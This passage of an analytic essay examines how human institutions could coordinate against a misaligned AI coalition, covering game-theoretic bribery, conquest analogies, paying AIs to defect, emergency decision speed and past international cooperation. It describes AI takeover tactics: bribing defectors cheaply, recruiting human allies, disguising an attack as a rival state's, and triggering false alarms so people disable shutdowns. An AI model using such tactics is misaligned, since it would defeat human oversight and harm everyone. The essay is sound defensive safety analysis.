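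In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a state that cheats today loses the benefits of later cooperation, so a bribe has to cover that loss. Suppose joint defence gives each state 1 unit a year, and a state that cheats gets 2 units that year and nothing afterwards. If the partnership has a 90% chance of surviving each year, cooperation is worth 10 units, and the bribe must exceed 8. If the chance is only 60%, cooperation is worth 2.5 units, and a bribe of slightly more than half a unit is enough. An outsider can therefore reduce the bribe it needs by spreading rumours that the partnership is about to end.

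### Rewarding those who stay out

In 2004, the economists Daron Acemoglu, Thierry Verdier and James Robinson used divide and rule to explain how corrupt rulers survive when nearly everyone would gain by removing them. In their model, two groups must act together to depose the ruler. If one group proposes this, the ruler can tax that group punitively and offer the proceeds to the other group for staying out.

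Suppose the ruler takes 40 units a year from each of groups A and B, and could take 90 from a group that rebelled. When A asks B for help, the ruler offers B the 90. Removing the ruler would save B 80 units over two years and 120 over three, so B refuses to help if it plans two years ahead and rebels if it plans three. If A expects B to plan only two years ahead, it never asks, and the ruler collects 80 units a year without ever handing over the reward.

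Income from natural resources or foreign aid strengthens the ruler's position. Another 50 units of oil money would raise the offer to 140, enough to tempt a group that plans three years ahead.

A misaligned AI coalition could use this method only once it could take a great deal from whichever group resisted first. The model therefore better fits an AI coalition trying to keep power than one trying to gain it.

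### Breaking a defence for almost nothing

An outsider without such power can still exploit the fact that no single member of a large group usually decides the outcome. *Bribing Voters* (Dal Bó, 2004) studies an outsider who bribes committee members to vote for a proposal they all oppose. The same method works against a common defence.

Suppose ten human groups each gain 10 units if a defence holds, and it holds if at least eight of them stay loyal. The outsider promises each group 10.01 units if its defection proves decisive, and 0.01 if it defects without making a difference. One group's choice then looks like this:

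| Other groups that stay loyal | It stays loyal | It defects |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 | 10 | 10 + 0.01 |
| 7 | 10 | 0 + 10.01 |
| 6 or fewer | 0 | 0 + 0.01 |

Defecting always leaves a group 0.01 units better off, so all ten defect. No group could have saved the defence by staying loyal, so no defection was decisive. The outsider pays 0.1 units in total, and the groups together lose 100. The outsider could also have succeeded by approaching only four groups.

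Ten groups with a vote each are cheaper to corrupt than a single group that controls the whole defence, which would have demanded more than 10 units. Dal Bó adds that talking to each other doesn't help the members, because a promise to stay loyal doesn't change what each gains by breaking it. He suggests this may help explain why interest groups get so much from politicians for so little. In American data he cites, the benefits are worth around 10,000 times what the groups spend.

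The price the outsider must pay depends on how many defections a defence can survive. If one defection is enough to ruin the defence, as with the containment of dangerous AI systems, the outsider needs to approach only two groups. When both defect, neither is decisive, because the other's defection would have ruined the defence anyway. If any one loyal group can hold the defence alone, the outsider has to win over all ten. Each group is then decisive, and the outsider must pay more than 100.

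Separate deals can also break up a coalition that has high fixed costs. In *Exploiting Plaintiffs Through Settlement*, Che and Spier (2008) found that a defendant facing many plaintiffs can settle with them for less than their claims are jointly worth, and that the problem worsens with more plaintiffs. Suppose ten states equally share the 50-unit cost of a warning system that gives each member, and only members, a benefit of 10. Each state has a net gain of 5, so an outsider must pay the first state 5 to leave. That departure raises the others' shares of the cost, so the second state needs only 4.4 and the fifth only 1.7. Once five have left, for a total of about 18, the remaining states gain nothing by carrying on. Members that foresee the collapse would settle for even less.

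Armies have paid for defections. According to *Coase Goes to War* (2011), a post on a legal blog, American special forces bribed Iraqi generals not to fight. The American commander, Tommy Franks, later told an interviewer that he had letters in which generals wrote that they now worked for him. A senior official compared the bribes with cruise missiles, which cost between $1 million and $2.5 million each. The generals probably expected Iraq to lose whatever they did, so they gave up little by taking the money.

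### Making the bribe expensive

Dal Bó's outsider must be able to see who defected and how many others did. If it can see only whether the defence failed, it has to offer three groups more than 10 units each, or about 30 in total. It has to offer the same amount if it can see defections but can offer only a flat payment for each one. However, a tiny flat payment can be enough if the groups are pessimistic. *Buying voters* (2024) points out that when every member of a committee expects the others to accept, no single member is decisive, so nobody has a reason to refuse.

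Hiding contributions from the AI side may therefore make defections more expensive to buy, but it also prevents allies from seeing who is free riding. Openness helps if governments fear being seen to defect. Suppose a defecting government would lose 2 units to public anger. The outsider then has to pay slightly more than 2 units to each of four groups to break the defence, or about 8 in total, instead of almost nothing. Dal Bó concludes that votes should be secret when members care mostly about the outcome, and public when they care mostly about how others judge their own vote.

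A real defence rarely has a known threshold, which makes it hard to write a promise about decisive defections. Even without a known threshold, bribes can be small compared with the damage they cause, because the outsider only has to compensate each group for the harm its defection does to itself. Suppose success is worth 10 units to each of ten groups, and each defection lowers the chance of success by five percentage points. Each defection then loses the defecting group 0.5 units on average and the ten groups together 5. An outsider who pays each group slightly more than 0.5 can turn all ten for about 5 units, and the groups together lose 50.

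The outsider also needs a reputation for paying. If exactly three of the ten groups defected, each would have been decisive, and the outsider would owe them about 30 units. The groups have to believe it would pay that amount, even though it plans to pay almost nothing. Dal Bó has in mind a large company that deals with successive legislatures and wants future legislators to trust it. An AI coalition that had just broken humanity's main defence might have little further use for human trust.

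Doubt about whether the AI will pay only partly protects against defection. Suppose a group thinks the AI has an even chance of keeping its promise, and the AI offers half a unit in advance. If the group is decisive, it can expect to lose about 5 units by defecting. It still gains on average by taking the advance and defecting if it thinks the chance of being decisive is below 10%.

The groups can block the scheme if they bind themselves before the offers arrive. If each puts down a deposit of 25 units that it forfeits by defecting, the outsider must pay at least 25 to each of four groups, about 100 in all. A larger deposit would raise the price further. Dal Bó notes that members need enough money for this and a reliable way to enforce the agreement. Legislators can use political parties to enforce it, but rival states have no court that could seize a deposit and would need a technical substitute.

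Humans could also counter the bribes with a fund that rewards loyalty. If it paid every loyal group 1 unit, the AI would have to offer defectors more than that. In Dal Bó's analysis, a rival bidder ends costless bribery, but if bidding is even slightly expensive, the rival may stay out and leave the briber unopposed. A standing fund would avoid this weakness because it exists before anyone makes an offer.

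Requiring unanimity to end a pact also helps protect it, because each member's vote to dissolve it is then decisive and the outsider has to buy every vote at full price. A veto over starting a pact, by contrast, makes agreement harder, as Mailath and Postlewaite showed. A unanimity rule cannot protect a defence that states can abandon without a vote, for example by leaving their networks unguarded.

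### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

In the early sixteenth century, small European forces defeated far larger opponents with the help of local allies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*, an essay for the research group AI Impacts, Kokotajlo (2020) argues from these conquests that a small AI could take over much of the world without godlike technology. He is an AI researcher, not a historian, and calls his explanation partly a guess.

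Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 men. Two years later, he made the final assault on the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlán, with about 1,000 Spaniards and between 80,000 and 200,000 local warriors, so the Spaniards made up roughly 1% of the army. Historians such as Matthew Restall therefore treat the war as partly a conflict among the peoples of Mexico. The allies resented Aztec rule. The most important of them, the city of Tlaxcala, had been at war with the Aztecs for decades, and its leaders may well have considered a few hundred strangers less dangerous than the neighboring empire.

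Kokotajlo writes that the Spaniards later betrayed their allies and took control of the whole region, violating the treaties they had signed. Tlaxcala did better than most. The historian Charles Gibson documented that it kept its own governing council under the Spanish crown and won various privileges. But it still owed tribute, lost much of its population to epidemics, and had no rival power left to turn to when the Spaniards broke their word.

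Francisco Pizarro arrived in Peru with 168 soldiers in 1532, during a civil war, and took the Inca emperor hostage. Some Inca generals helped him take the capital, Cuzco. The Spaniards then ruled through Manco Inca, a prince who accepted the throne from them. When he realized that he was a puppet, he rebelled and wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco.

Between 1506 and 1513, Afonso de Albuquerque seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal, usually with about a thousand Europeans. He too relied on local rivalries. The king of Cochin, in southern India, wanted protection against his stronger neighbour, Calicut. The Portuguese protected him, but they also built a fort on his land, and he became increasingly dependent on them.

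Disease complicates the comparison. Smallpox spread through Mexico during the war. In Peru it had probably killed the previous emperor and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and their deaths set off the civil war he exploited. Readers of the essay, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease therefore mattered much more than Kokotajlo allowed. Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might require "times of chaos & disruption", then withdrew it after reading three long history books.

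Kokotajlo can point to Afonso, who had no help from plague or civil war. But Afonso took ports rather than empires, which is a smaller feat. In the Aztec and Inca cases, much depends on how an epidemic affects a state's power. If a state that loses most of its people loses a similar proportion of its power, the Aztecs and Incas still had the advantage of vastly outnumbering the Spaniards. If the epidemic also destroys the chain of command, the survivors may hardly be able to fight as a state.

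Technology helped the conquerors but did not decide the outcome. Steel, horses and guns were new to the Aztecs and Incas, but guns were few and armoured men could still be killed. Some of Afonso's enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo doubts that 500 local warriors with Cortés's equipment could have conquered Mexico. He credits the Europeans' experience of earlier conquests, which had taught them when they could break a promise and how to recruit allies.

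That experience did not guarantee success. Pánfilo de Narváez, whom the Spanish authorities had sent to arrest Cortés in 1520, led about 300 men into Florida in 1528. He found no empire with resentful subjects to recruit, and only four of the men survived.

The conquests show that a side with about 1% of the soldiers can win if others do most of its fighting. They are poor evidence of how often this happens, because Kokotajlo chose famous successes, and two of the three came with an epidemic. Tlaxcala's leaders also knew almost nothing about Spain, whereas people have been discussing AI takeover for decades. But AI systems trained on human writing may understand human quarrels much better than Cortés understood Mexican ones.

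The comparison with Cortés is most useful for imagining who would be on each side. Kokotajlo suggests a conflict between humans with AI advisers and humans without them that leaves the advisers as the real rulers. In a world that also has aligned AI, a state losing to a rival might accept help from a misaligned system for the same reason Tlaxcala accepted help from Cortés. The immediate enemy would be human, and the new ally would seem weak enough to deal with later.

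### Making offers to misaligned AIs

Humans could try the same methods on misaligned AIs. *Let’s compensate misaligned AIs that help us prevent AI takeover* proposes promising a large reward, given once humans are safe, to any misaligned AI that cooperated with humans when it could have helped a takeover. An AI that admits to being misaligned would get a smaller reward immediately, such as some computing time in a secure environment. This first reward has to be something the AI can't use against people.

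The proposal gives a condition for when an AI should side with humans:

C × h > (T − C) × d

Here C is the value the AI places on the humans' reward, T is the value it places on an AI takeover, h is the chance that humans win even if the AI works against them, and d is the chance that its choice decides the outcome. Suppose T is 100, C is 20 and h is 70%. The left side is then 14. If the AI has a 1% chance of being decisive, the right side is 0.8, so it should cooperate. It should switch sides once that chance exceeds 17.5%.

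So offers work best on AIs that individually matter little, as bribes do in human groups. They also work better on an AI with modest wants. If a trillion dollars would satisfy it completely, humans can match anything a takeover would bring it, and T − C falls to zero. An AI that always wants more would require a much larger share of the future.

Other AIs can promise a reward too, for helping them win. If that reward is worth R, the right side of the condition grows by R × (1 − h). In the example with a 1% chance of being decisive, any believable offer worth more than 44 would outbid the humans.

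Humans could reduce T by ensuring that successive generations of AI don't share goals. An AI that can't take over on its own may hope that a later model will do so on its behalf. If developers vary the training enough that a misaligned successor would have different goals, the older system has less to gain from helping it. Nobody knows whether there is a cheap way to do this, since similar tasks may produce similar goals even when the details vary.

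A reward payable after victory has the same weakness as the Spaniards' treaties, because the winners no longer need the ally by then. The proposal recommends that developers put their promises in writing where AIs will read them, set money aside, and build a record of keeping promises by starting now to pay AIs that disclose misalignment. A very rich future civilisation could also easily afford to keep the promise. But developers often test AI systems with invented situations, so an AI that receives an offer has reason to suspect another test. Developers would probably have to keep some channel in which they never lie to AIs.

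Paying AIs to cooperate has an advantage over training them to do so. Developers can't simply reward AIs in training for confessing that they are misaligned, because this would teach every AI to confess, whether or not it was true. A promised payment can influence behaviour that nobody can check at the time, as long as humans can later identify which AIs cooperated.

Dal Bó's method would suit a conspiracy that one informer can expose. Humans could promise each of two AIs a large reward if it alone reported the conspiracy, and a small one if both did. Each would then do better by reporting, whether or not the other did, provided it valued the large reward more than its share of a successful takeover.

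Rewarding AIs for reporting each other may not work. Two copies of one model that expect to make the same choice would see that they each get a small reward if both report, but could win control of the world if both stay silent. If they trust this reasoning, they can rely on each other as if they had signed a binding contract, an advantage rival states lack. So far, copies have not reliably cooperated this way in Anthropic's prisoner's dilemma experiments. More capable AIs might also find ways to prove their commitments to each other.

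The proposal's reply is that an AI that cannot trust humans, whom it can talk to openly, has even less reason to trust unknown future AIs. This argument is persuasive for AIs of roughly human ability that cannot take over alone. It is weaker, as the proposal acknowledges, for more capable AIs that already know each other and could take over together. Offers are therefore most promising early on, when the AIs that accept them could still do useful safety work.

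Divisions among humans make the offers less valuable. A company can promise a reward, but if a rival company or a state ends up in charge, it may not honour the promise. If the AI in the example thinks the promise has a 25% chance of surviving such a change, it should side with humans only if its chance of being decisive is below about 3.7%, rather than 17.5%. A promise backed jointly by the main governments and developers would be more believable, but they would first have to agree on what to offer and who would pay.

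## Can human institutions decide quickly enough?

Human groups that agree on terms and refuse every bribe can still lose by acting too late. Decision latency is the time between a warning and an authorised, effective response. It has four stages: someone detects the problem, those in charge agree on what is happening, someone with authority approves a response, and people or machines carry it out.

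AI shortens detection the most, because it can monitor millions of machines at once. It can also help people agree on what is happening by tracing an attack to its source, though a government may not trust a rival's AI to identify the attacker. Authorisation depends on human consent, so it takes as long as the slowest person whose approval is needed. Execution can take milliseconds when software can disconnect a server, but it takes much longer if the owner of a data centre refuses to switch it off and someone has to drive there and do it.

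Early detection doesn't guarantee a quick response. In the Hugging Face incident, sixteen days passed between OpenAI's first alert and the lock-out, even though no government had to approve anything.

### Waiting for the last signature

Suppose each party takes a random time, averaging seven days, to consent to a joint response. The parties decide independently, and one that has already deliberated for a week is no closer to a decision than one that has just started. If all n parties must agree, the average wait in days is

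7 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n)

That is 7 days for one party, about 20 for ten and 41 for 195, roughly the number of countries in the world. Half of those 41 days go on waiting for the last ten countries. If k consents are enough, the average wait falls to

7 × (1/n + 1/(n − 1) + … + 1/(n − k + 1))

The table compares these waits with a threat that keeps doubling:

| Who must consent | Average wait | Growth if the threat doubles every 6 days | Growth if it doubles every 3 days |
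|---|---|---|---|
| One party | 7 days | 2 times | 5 times |
| All of 10 | 20.5 days | 11 times | 114 times |
| 7 of 10 | 7.7 days | 2 times | 6 times |
| All of 195 | 41 days | 114 times | 13,000 times |
| 130 of 195 | 7.7 days | 2 times | 6 times |

The number of parties hardly matters under a two-thirds rule, but under unanimity it can turn a manageable threat into an overwhelming one. One time in twenty, the 195 countries would take more than 58 days to decide, and a threat that doubles every three days would grow almost another fiftyfold in the time beyond the average.

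A majority vote is enough to pay for a software repair, but it may not be enough for containment, because the 65 countries that haven't consented could still host the AI. They would have to agree beforehand to be bound by the vote. Real governments also watch each other, so one great power's decision might bring a dozen allies along within hours, or every government might wait for another to act first.

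If AI advisers cut each party's average decision time from seven days to one, even unanimity among 195 parties would take only about six days. But a government that spends most of the week winning over its coalition partners won't save much time by getting its briefing sooner.

### The first weeks of COVID-19

On 30 December 2019, health officials in Wuhan, China, sent hospitals two urgent notices about an unexplained pneumonia. The World Health Organization (WHO) heard about it the next day by three routes and alerted every government on 5 January. Chinese scientists had developed a test by 10 January.

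Agreement took longer. Chinese experts publicly confirmed on 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. WHO's emergency committee met on 22 and 23 January and split over whether to recommend declaring an international emergency, the organisation's highest level of alert. The committee met again on 30 January, and WHO declared the emergency that day, when there were 98 cases in 18 countries outside China. Jee (2020), a committee member, writes in *WHO International Health Regulations Emergency Committee for the COVID-19 outbreak* that one purpose of the declaration was to make countries with weak health systems prepare promptly.

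Many countries, rich and poor, did little about COVID-19 until March 2020. By 11 March, when WHO first called the outbreak a pandemic, 114 countries had reported a total of 118,000 cases. The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response, in *COVID-19* (2021), concluded that the outbreak had probably met the criteria for an emergency by 22 January, and called February "a lost month". The panel thought that most countries hadn't understood the threat and that waiting had seemed cheaper than acting. It acknowledged that it was judging with hindsight.

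Cases outside China rose from 98 to 176 in the five days after the declaration, so they were doubling about every six days. At that rate, the outbreak would have grown by a factor of about 2.5 in the eight days between 22 and 30 January, and by a factor of more than 100 in the 41 days between the declaration and 11 March. These figures are rough because countries were mainly testing people with symptoms who had recently been in Wuhan. Still, the delay in making the declaration probably did much less damage than countries' slow response afterward.

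The Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response found that countries that acted early did much better than those that waited. National responses worked best where it was clear who could make decisions. Several Asian countries had set up clear chains of command after the SARS epidemic of 2003, so they had largely settled who had authority years before COVID-19.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

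Some stock market emergencies have ended before any committee could have met. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, a large investor's program began selling about $4.1 billion of futures on a share index, regardless of the price. Other programs passed the contracts back and forth. Many buyers withdrew, and some shares briefly sold for a penny. At its lowest point, the Dow Jones index was about 9% below the previous day's close, and most of that drop took only minutes.

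At 2:45 p.m., an automatic rule on the Chicago futures exchange paused trading in the index futures for five seconds. Their price stopped falling and then recovered, and by 3 p.m. most shares were back near their earlier prices. The market-wide halt at the time required a fall of at least 10%, so it never applied. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in single shares, but other exchanges kept trading them, so many orders went there.

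US regulators responded with rules for all the exchanges. From June 2010, if the price of a large company's stock moved 10% within five minutes, trading in it stopped on every exchange for five minutes. In 2013, price bands began to replace these pauses, and new market-wide halts took effect. A 7% or 13% fall in the S&P 500 now normally stops trading for 15 minutes, and a 20% fall closes the market for the day. The 7% halt was triggered four times in March 2020, and nobody had to decide first whether the panic was justified.

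### Authority granted in advance

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends similar circuit breakers for accidents in which AI agents interact too fast for people to follow. For example, a data centre might have an automatic kill switch, and disconnect if the switch failed. For an AI that deliberately works against human control, Gruetzemacher instead recommends escalating in steps, from isolating the system to cutting networks and finally power, with higher officials approving each step. Misaligned AI agents acting as one side would be the second kind of problem, which calls for the slower method. Gruetzemacher adds that an automatic shutdown with an extreme threshold may still be useful if humans can no longer coordinate a response.

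A trigger works only if people can observe it in time. The international health rules require a country to notify WHO of even a single case of smallpox. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) found that the triggers in AI laws mostly require harm to have occurred. In California, the theft of a model's weights, the numbers that make up the system, counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer might know that a dangerous system had escaped long before anyone could identify a victim.

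Gomez and colleagues would require immediate escalation if a developer lost control of its AI, whether or not anyone had been hurt. They consider such triggers justified when there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely, and nobody can see both the danger and its consequences. They tested their rules on ten cases, five of which led to full escalation. The one case they classed as loss of control led only to an alert, so deciding what counts as losing control may take time.

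A standing mandate gives a body money and permission to act before anyone knows what the emergency will be. Governments and foundations launched CEPI in 2017 to fund vaccine research. By 20 January 2020, ten days before WHO declared an emergency, it was backing some of the first COVID-19 vaccine candidates. CEPI could act this early partly because nobody else had to change their behaviour. A body with a mandate to shut down other people's computers would need much stronger powers.

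Central banks have gone further by agreeing in advance to lend to each other. In a swap line, two central banks exchange currencies and agree to reverse the exchange later at the same rate. The US Federal Reserve and five other central banks made their temporary swap lines permanent in 2013. When banks around the world ran short of dollars in March 2020, the six announced cheaper loans through these lines on Sunday the 15th. Nine other central banks had to wait until the 19th, when the Federal Reserve offered them temporary lines.

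States could arrange emergency loans of compute in much the same way. If they set the terms before anyone knew who would need help, they would have less reason to haggle during an attack. But a swap line is fairly safe for the lender, because the borrowing central bank must repay it even if the banks that receive the dollars fail. A state that lent compute to a rival, or let an outsider switch off its data centres, would take a much larger risk.

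### False alarms

Suppose a monitoring system checks 1,000 data centres every day and wrongly reports an escape once in 100,000 checks. It would raise about 37 false alarms per decade. If it also caught one real escape in that time, about 97% of its alarms would be false. That many false alarms may be acceptable if each alarm disconnects one data centre for an hour, but not if it cuts off a country's electricity. Gruetzemacher generally opposes automatic shutdowns of critical infrastructure for this reason.

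False alarms can also slow the response to the next emergency. *Lack of Cultural Competency in International Aid Responses*, a paper on Ebola in Liberia, links WHO's hesitation in 2014 partly to its earlier overreaction to the 2009 flu pandemic. The Ebola outbreak met the legal criteria for an international emergency in March, but WHO didn't declare one until August. Waiting for certainty is dangerous too. According to *Science for Pandemic Preparedness* (2025), independent reviews of the responses to SARS and COVID-19 found that health authorities had wrongly waited for "sufficient" evidence.

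Automatic halts can cause the panic they are meant to stop. In January 2016, China introduced a rule that paused share trading after a 5% fall and closed the market for the day after 7%. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, apparently in part because investors rushed to sell before the next halt. Regulators then suspended the rule. An AI coalition could deliberately trigger halts, either to cause the damage of a shutdown or to set off so many false alarms that people disable the halt mechanism.

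A mistaken response could start a war between hostile states. In September 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated that American missiles were on their way. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm and reported it as one. An automatic response would have left no room for that judgement. Cutting a network cable is much less dangerous than launching a missile, but a rival that suddenly lost its connections might think it was under attack.

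A sensible compromise is to automate only steps that do little harm and can be reversed, and have people decide what follows. This also requires a rule for what happens if they can't decide. A one-hour halt would have to be renewed nearly a thousand times to cover the 41 days that 195 countries need for unanimity. If the halt instead continued until a majority voted to lift it, slow decisions would no longer help the AI side. But states might refuse to join a system that could keep their data centres offline for weeks.

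### Rehearsing an escape

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four RAND exercises in which current and former US officials and policy analysts advised the president during a fictional cyberattack. The attack killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and similar attacks happened around the world. At first nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the story, the participants learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried out the attack and were spreading through the world's computers.

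The participants' plans depended on whom they blamed. They wanted to prepare for conflict around Taiwan if China was responsible, but wanted China's help to lock down networks if the culprit was a rogue AI. They thought doing both would be very difficult, so an AI coalition could gain time just by making its attack look like a rival state's. Participants identified a few steps that made sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. States could authorise these steps in advance without settling who was to blame.

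Participants also doubted that the US government could shut down the affected machines, and said nobody had planned how to do it. They expected diplomatic cooperation to be hard to arrange in time and wanted a channel to China set up in advance. In one exercise, they pointed out that the AI might have compromised the phones and networks they would use to coordinate.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports similar problems among senior German, Dutch and French officials. Without agreed thresholds for a national crisis, the officials spent time debating what they were facing, and international negotiations were too slow to help. This case was easier in that the attackers were criminals using an AI model, not an AI acting for itself, but harder in that the government in the scenario had funded the model's developer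 and would have had to admit a mistake in order to act.

The exercises suggest that agreement and authorisation would cause most of the trouble in a real response, but none of these findings shows how many hours or days that response would take. For example, the week before the Americans learned who was responsible was part of the script.

Existing plans have gaps at the same stages. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) found no clear threshold for when losing control of an AI should trigger an emergency response. In February 2026, the British minister Dan Jarvis told Parliament that the government's AI risk register included loss-of-control scenarios (Jarvis, *Artificial Intelligence*). But a 2025 report by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, found that the government lacked the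 powers to intervene in an AI crisis (as cited in Whittaker, *Preparing for AI Emergencies*).

### AI needs time too

A united AI side could decide in seconds and still need years to build chip factories and power stations. Gruetzemacher lists five things an AI would need to operate worldwide: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. Humans control nearly all of them at the start. If an AI coalition's physical resources doubled every year, they would grow by only about 8% in the 41 days that unanimity takes. Speed therefore matters most in digital conflict, where an AI can copy itself or break into thousands of machines in a day.

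Digital and physical conflict are hard to separate. An AI could break into existing factories or vehicles instead of building its own, and it could pay people to do physical work. Its early digital gains could also make a later physical response much more disruptive. Gruetzemacher describes a short window in which an escaped AI still depends on a few computers that people can identify. During that window, shutting down one data centre may be enough. Once copies have spread to many networks and home devices, governments may have to disconnect large parts of the economy, and hidden copies could restart when the connections come back.

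A slow threat also gives rivals time to argue. In the war of attrition between two states over who pays for a joint defence, the states delayed longest when each month of waiting did them little harm. Years of warning would help only if the states used them to settle who may order a shutdown and what would trigger it.

They could also use the time to make a shutdown less harmful. Gruetzemacher recommends food reserves, more secure medicine supplies and backup power, partly because leaders are more likely to approve a drastic measure if they know their people can survive it.

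## How well has humanity cooperated against shared threats so far?

Governments have dealt with several dangers that none of them could remove alone. They eradicated smallpox, almost ended production of ozone-depleting chemicals, and kept nuclear weapons to nine states. They have done much worse at cutting carbon emissions and sharing COVID-19 vaccines.

| Threat | Who had to act | Costs and benefits | Checking | Penalties | Result |
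|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Every country with cases, plus a few donors | Cheap, with large savings for donors | Easy | None | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Ozone loss | A few producers, then everyone | Worthwhile for the US even alone | Fairly easy | Trade bans | About 98% of the chemicals gone |
| Nuclear spread | Every state able to build a bomb | Good for most states, a sacrifice for some | Hard | Sanctions, if no great power vetoes them | Nine nuclear states |
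| Climate change | All large emitters | Costs now, shared benefits later | Fairly easy | Almost none | Fossil CO2 emissions up about two-thirds since 1990 |
| Vaccine shortage | Rich states and manufacturers | Giving up scarce doses at home | Easy | None | Less than half the target by the end of 2021 |

No single column explains the results. Vaccine doses are easy to count, yet countries shared them badly, and the smallpox campaign succeeded without penalties. Success seems to depend more on whether a country would do its part out of self-interest and, if not, whether other countries can change that.

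### When one country can undo the rest

Eradicating smallpox was a weakest-link problem, because any country that still had cases could reinfect the others. In 1967, when WHO stepped up its campaign, the disease infected at least 10 million people a year and killed about 2 million. Ten years later, a hospital cook in Somalia became the last person to catch it naturally.

The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million. The United States had no smallpox, but in 1968 it spent about $150 million on vaccination and border checks to keep the disease out. It therefore had good reason to help pay for vaccination in Africa and Asia. The Soviet Union donated more than a billion doses of vaccine during the Cold War. Even so, the campaign often ran short of money.

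It was easy to check whether smallpox was gone because nearly everyone who had it developed a visible rash, and animals didn't carry the virus. In 1978, WHO also offered $1,000 to anyone who reported a confirmed case. But nobody could check what governments did with the virus in secret. The Soviet Union, which had first proposed worldwide eradication, later developed smallpox as a weapon.

No country gained from having smallpox among its people, but a state may feel safer with a nuclear bomb. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970, let five states keep theirs for the time being and barred all other members from acquiring any. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006, and sanctions have not made it disarm.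 South Africa built six bombs and then dismantled them.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. The United States promised to defend many of its allies, and it put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they explored building their own nuclear weapons. As Olson would have expected, a member with a very large stake contributed much of the effort. Inspection also had limits. For years, inspectors visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared, but they learned of its secret weapons programme only after the 1991 Gulf War.

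Containing misaligned AI partly resembles both eradicating smallpox and controlling nuclear weapons. No laboratory wants its system to escape, just as no country wanted smallpox. But a laboratory may gain a lot by building a more dangerous system than its rivals have, and that work, like a nuclear weapons programme, is easy to hide.

### Why the ozone treaty worked

In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production of CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. *Lessons for COP30*, an article from the environmental news site Earth.Org, reports that countries have phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances. Scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to recover to its 1980 level by about 2040.

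The economist Scott Barrett, who co-wrote the threshold experiments on climate negotiations, explained this success in *Environment and Statecraft* (2003). One reason is that the United States stood to gain from cutting CFCs even if no other country did. The US government estimated that the cuts would cost the country $21 billion and that Americans would gain about $1.4 trillion if the US acted alone, mainly by avoiding deaths from skin cancer, or about $3.6 trillion if every country made cuts.

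The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007), in *Of Montreal and Kyoto*, compared these figures with estimates for the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty. Kyoto would have cost the United States about $325 billion and brought it about $12 billion in benefits. Later research found that climate change does more damage than these estimates assumed, but even benefits ten times as large would have been less than the cost to the United States.

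Many other countries had less to gain from protecting ozone, and Barrett attributes much of their participation to a ban on trade in CFCs with countries outside the treaty. Suppose, for example, that there are 101 countries, and that cutting CFCs costs a country 10 units and gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. Without a trade ban, each country loses 9 units by joining, so none joins, although each would gain 91 if they all did.

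Now suppose members stop trading with non-members, and each lost trading partner costs a country 0.2 units. This turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt, in which a country does better by joining only if enough others join. If all 100 others have joined, a country that stays out saves 9 units but loses 20 in trade, so it joins. If nobody else has joined, a country that joins loses 29. Joining becomes the better choice once at least 73 others have joined.

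A treaty of this kind must attract enough members to pass its tipping point. The Montreal Protocol took effect only once at least eleven countries with two-thirds of the world's consumption of the controlled chemicals had ratified it, so early members didn't risk acting alone. A fund later paid poorer countries' extra costs. Barrett also thought the threat to restrict trade with non-members was believable because members had their own reason to carry it out. Otherwise, CFC production could have moved to countries outside the treaty.

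Climate negotiators could not threaten trade restrictions as easily. Making almost anything releases some carbon, so a ban on all trade with non-members would badly hurt members too, and a narrower ban would require members to calculate the carbon released in making each product. Since January 2026, the European Union has applied a carbon charge to a few imports, such as steel and cement.

A country that missed its Kyoto Protocol target had to make extra cuts in the next period, but it could avoid this penalty by simply refusing to take part in that period. The United States never ratified the treaty, and Canada withdrew in 2011. Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries choose their own targets and face no penalty for missing them, and the United States has left twice.

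Efforts to limit climate change have had some success. In 2025, the UN estimated that current policies would lead to about 2.8°C of warming this century, which is less than forecasters expected before 2015. Much of the improvement comes from cheap solar panels and batteries, which make cutting emissions less of a sacrifice. Phasing out CFCs was also easier because their makers had substitutes to sell. Cheaper ways to make AI systems safe could help in the same way, perhaps more than a better treaty.

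### Sharing a scarce vaccine

COVAX, a scheme that WHO and two partner organisations launched in 2020, was supposed to buy COVID-19 vaccines for the whole world and share them fairly. It aimed to deliver 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered about 900 million. By then, about three-quarters of people in rich countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in the poorest countries. COVAX had delivered nearly 2 billion doses when it closed at the end of 2023, but by then the worst of the pandemic was over.

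Rich countries joined COVAX but also signed their own contracts with manufacturers, which put them ahead of it in the queue. India, home to COVAX's main supplier, stopped most vaccine exports between March and November 2021 because its own people were dying. A government that gave away doses would have had to explain this to voters still waiting for theirs. States sharing compute during an AI attack would face similar pressure.

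In May 2025, WHO's member states adopted a Pandemic Agreement intended to improve cooperation in future pandemics. In the committee vote, 124 countries voted in favour, none voted against and 11 abstained. The United States had withdrawn from the talks. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their vaccines, tests and treatments for WHO, at least half of that as a donation.

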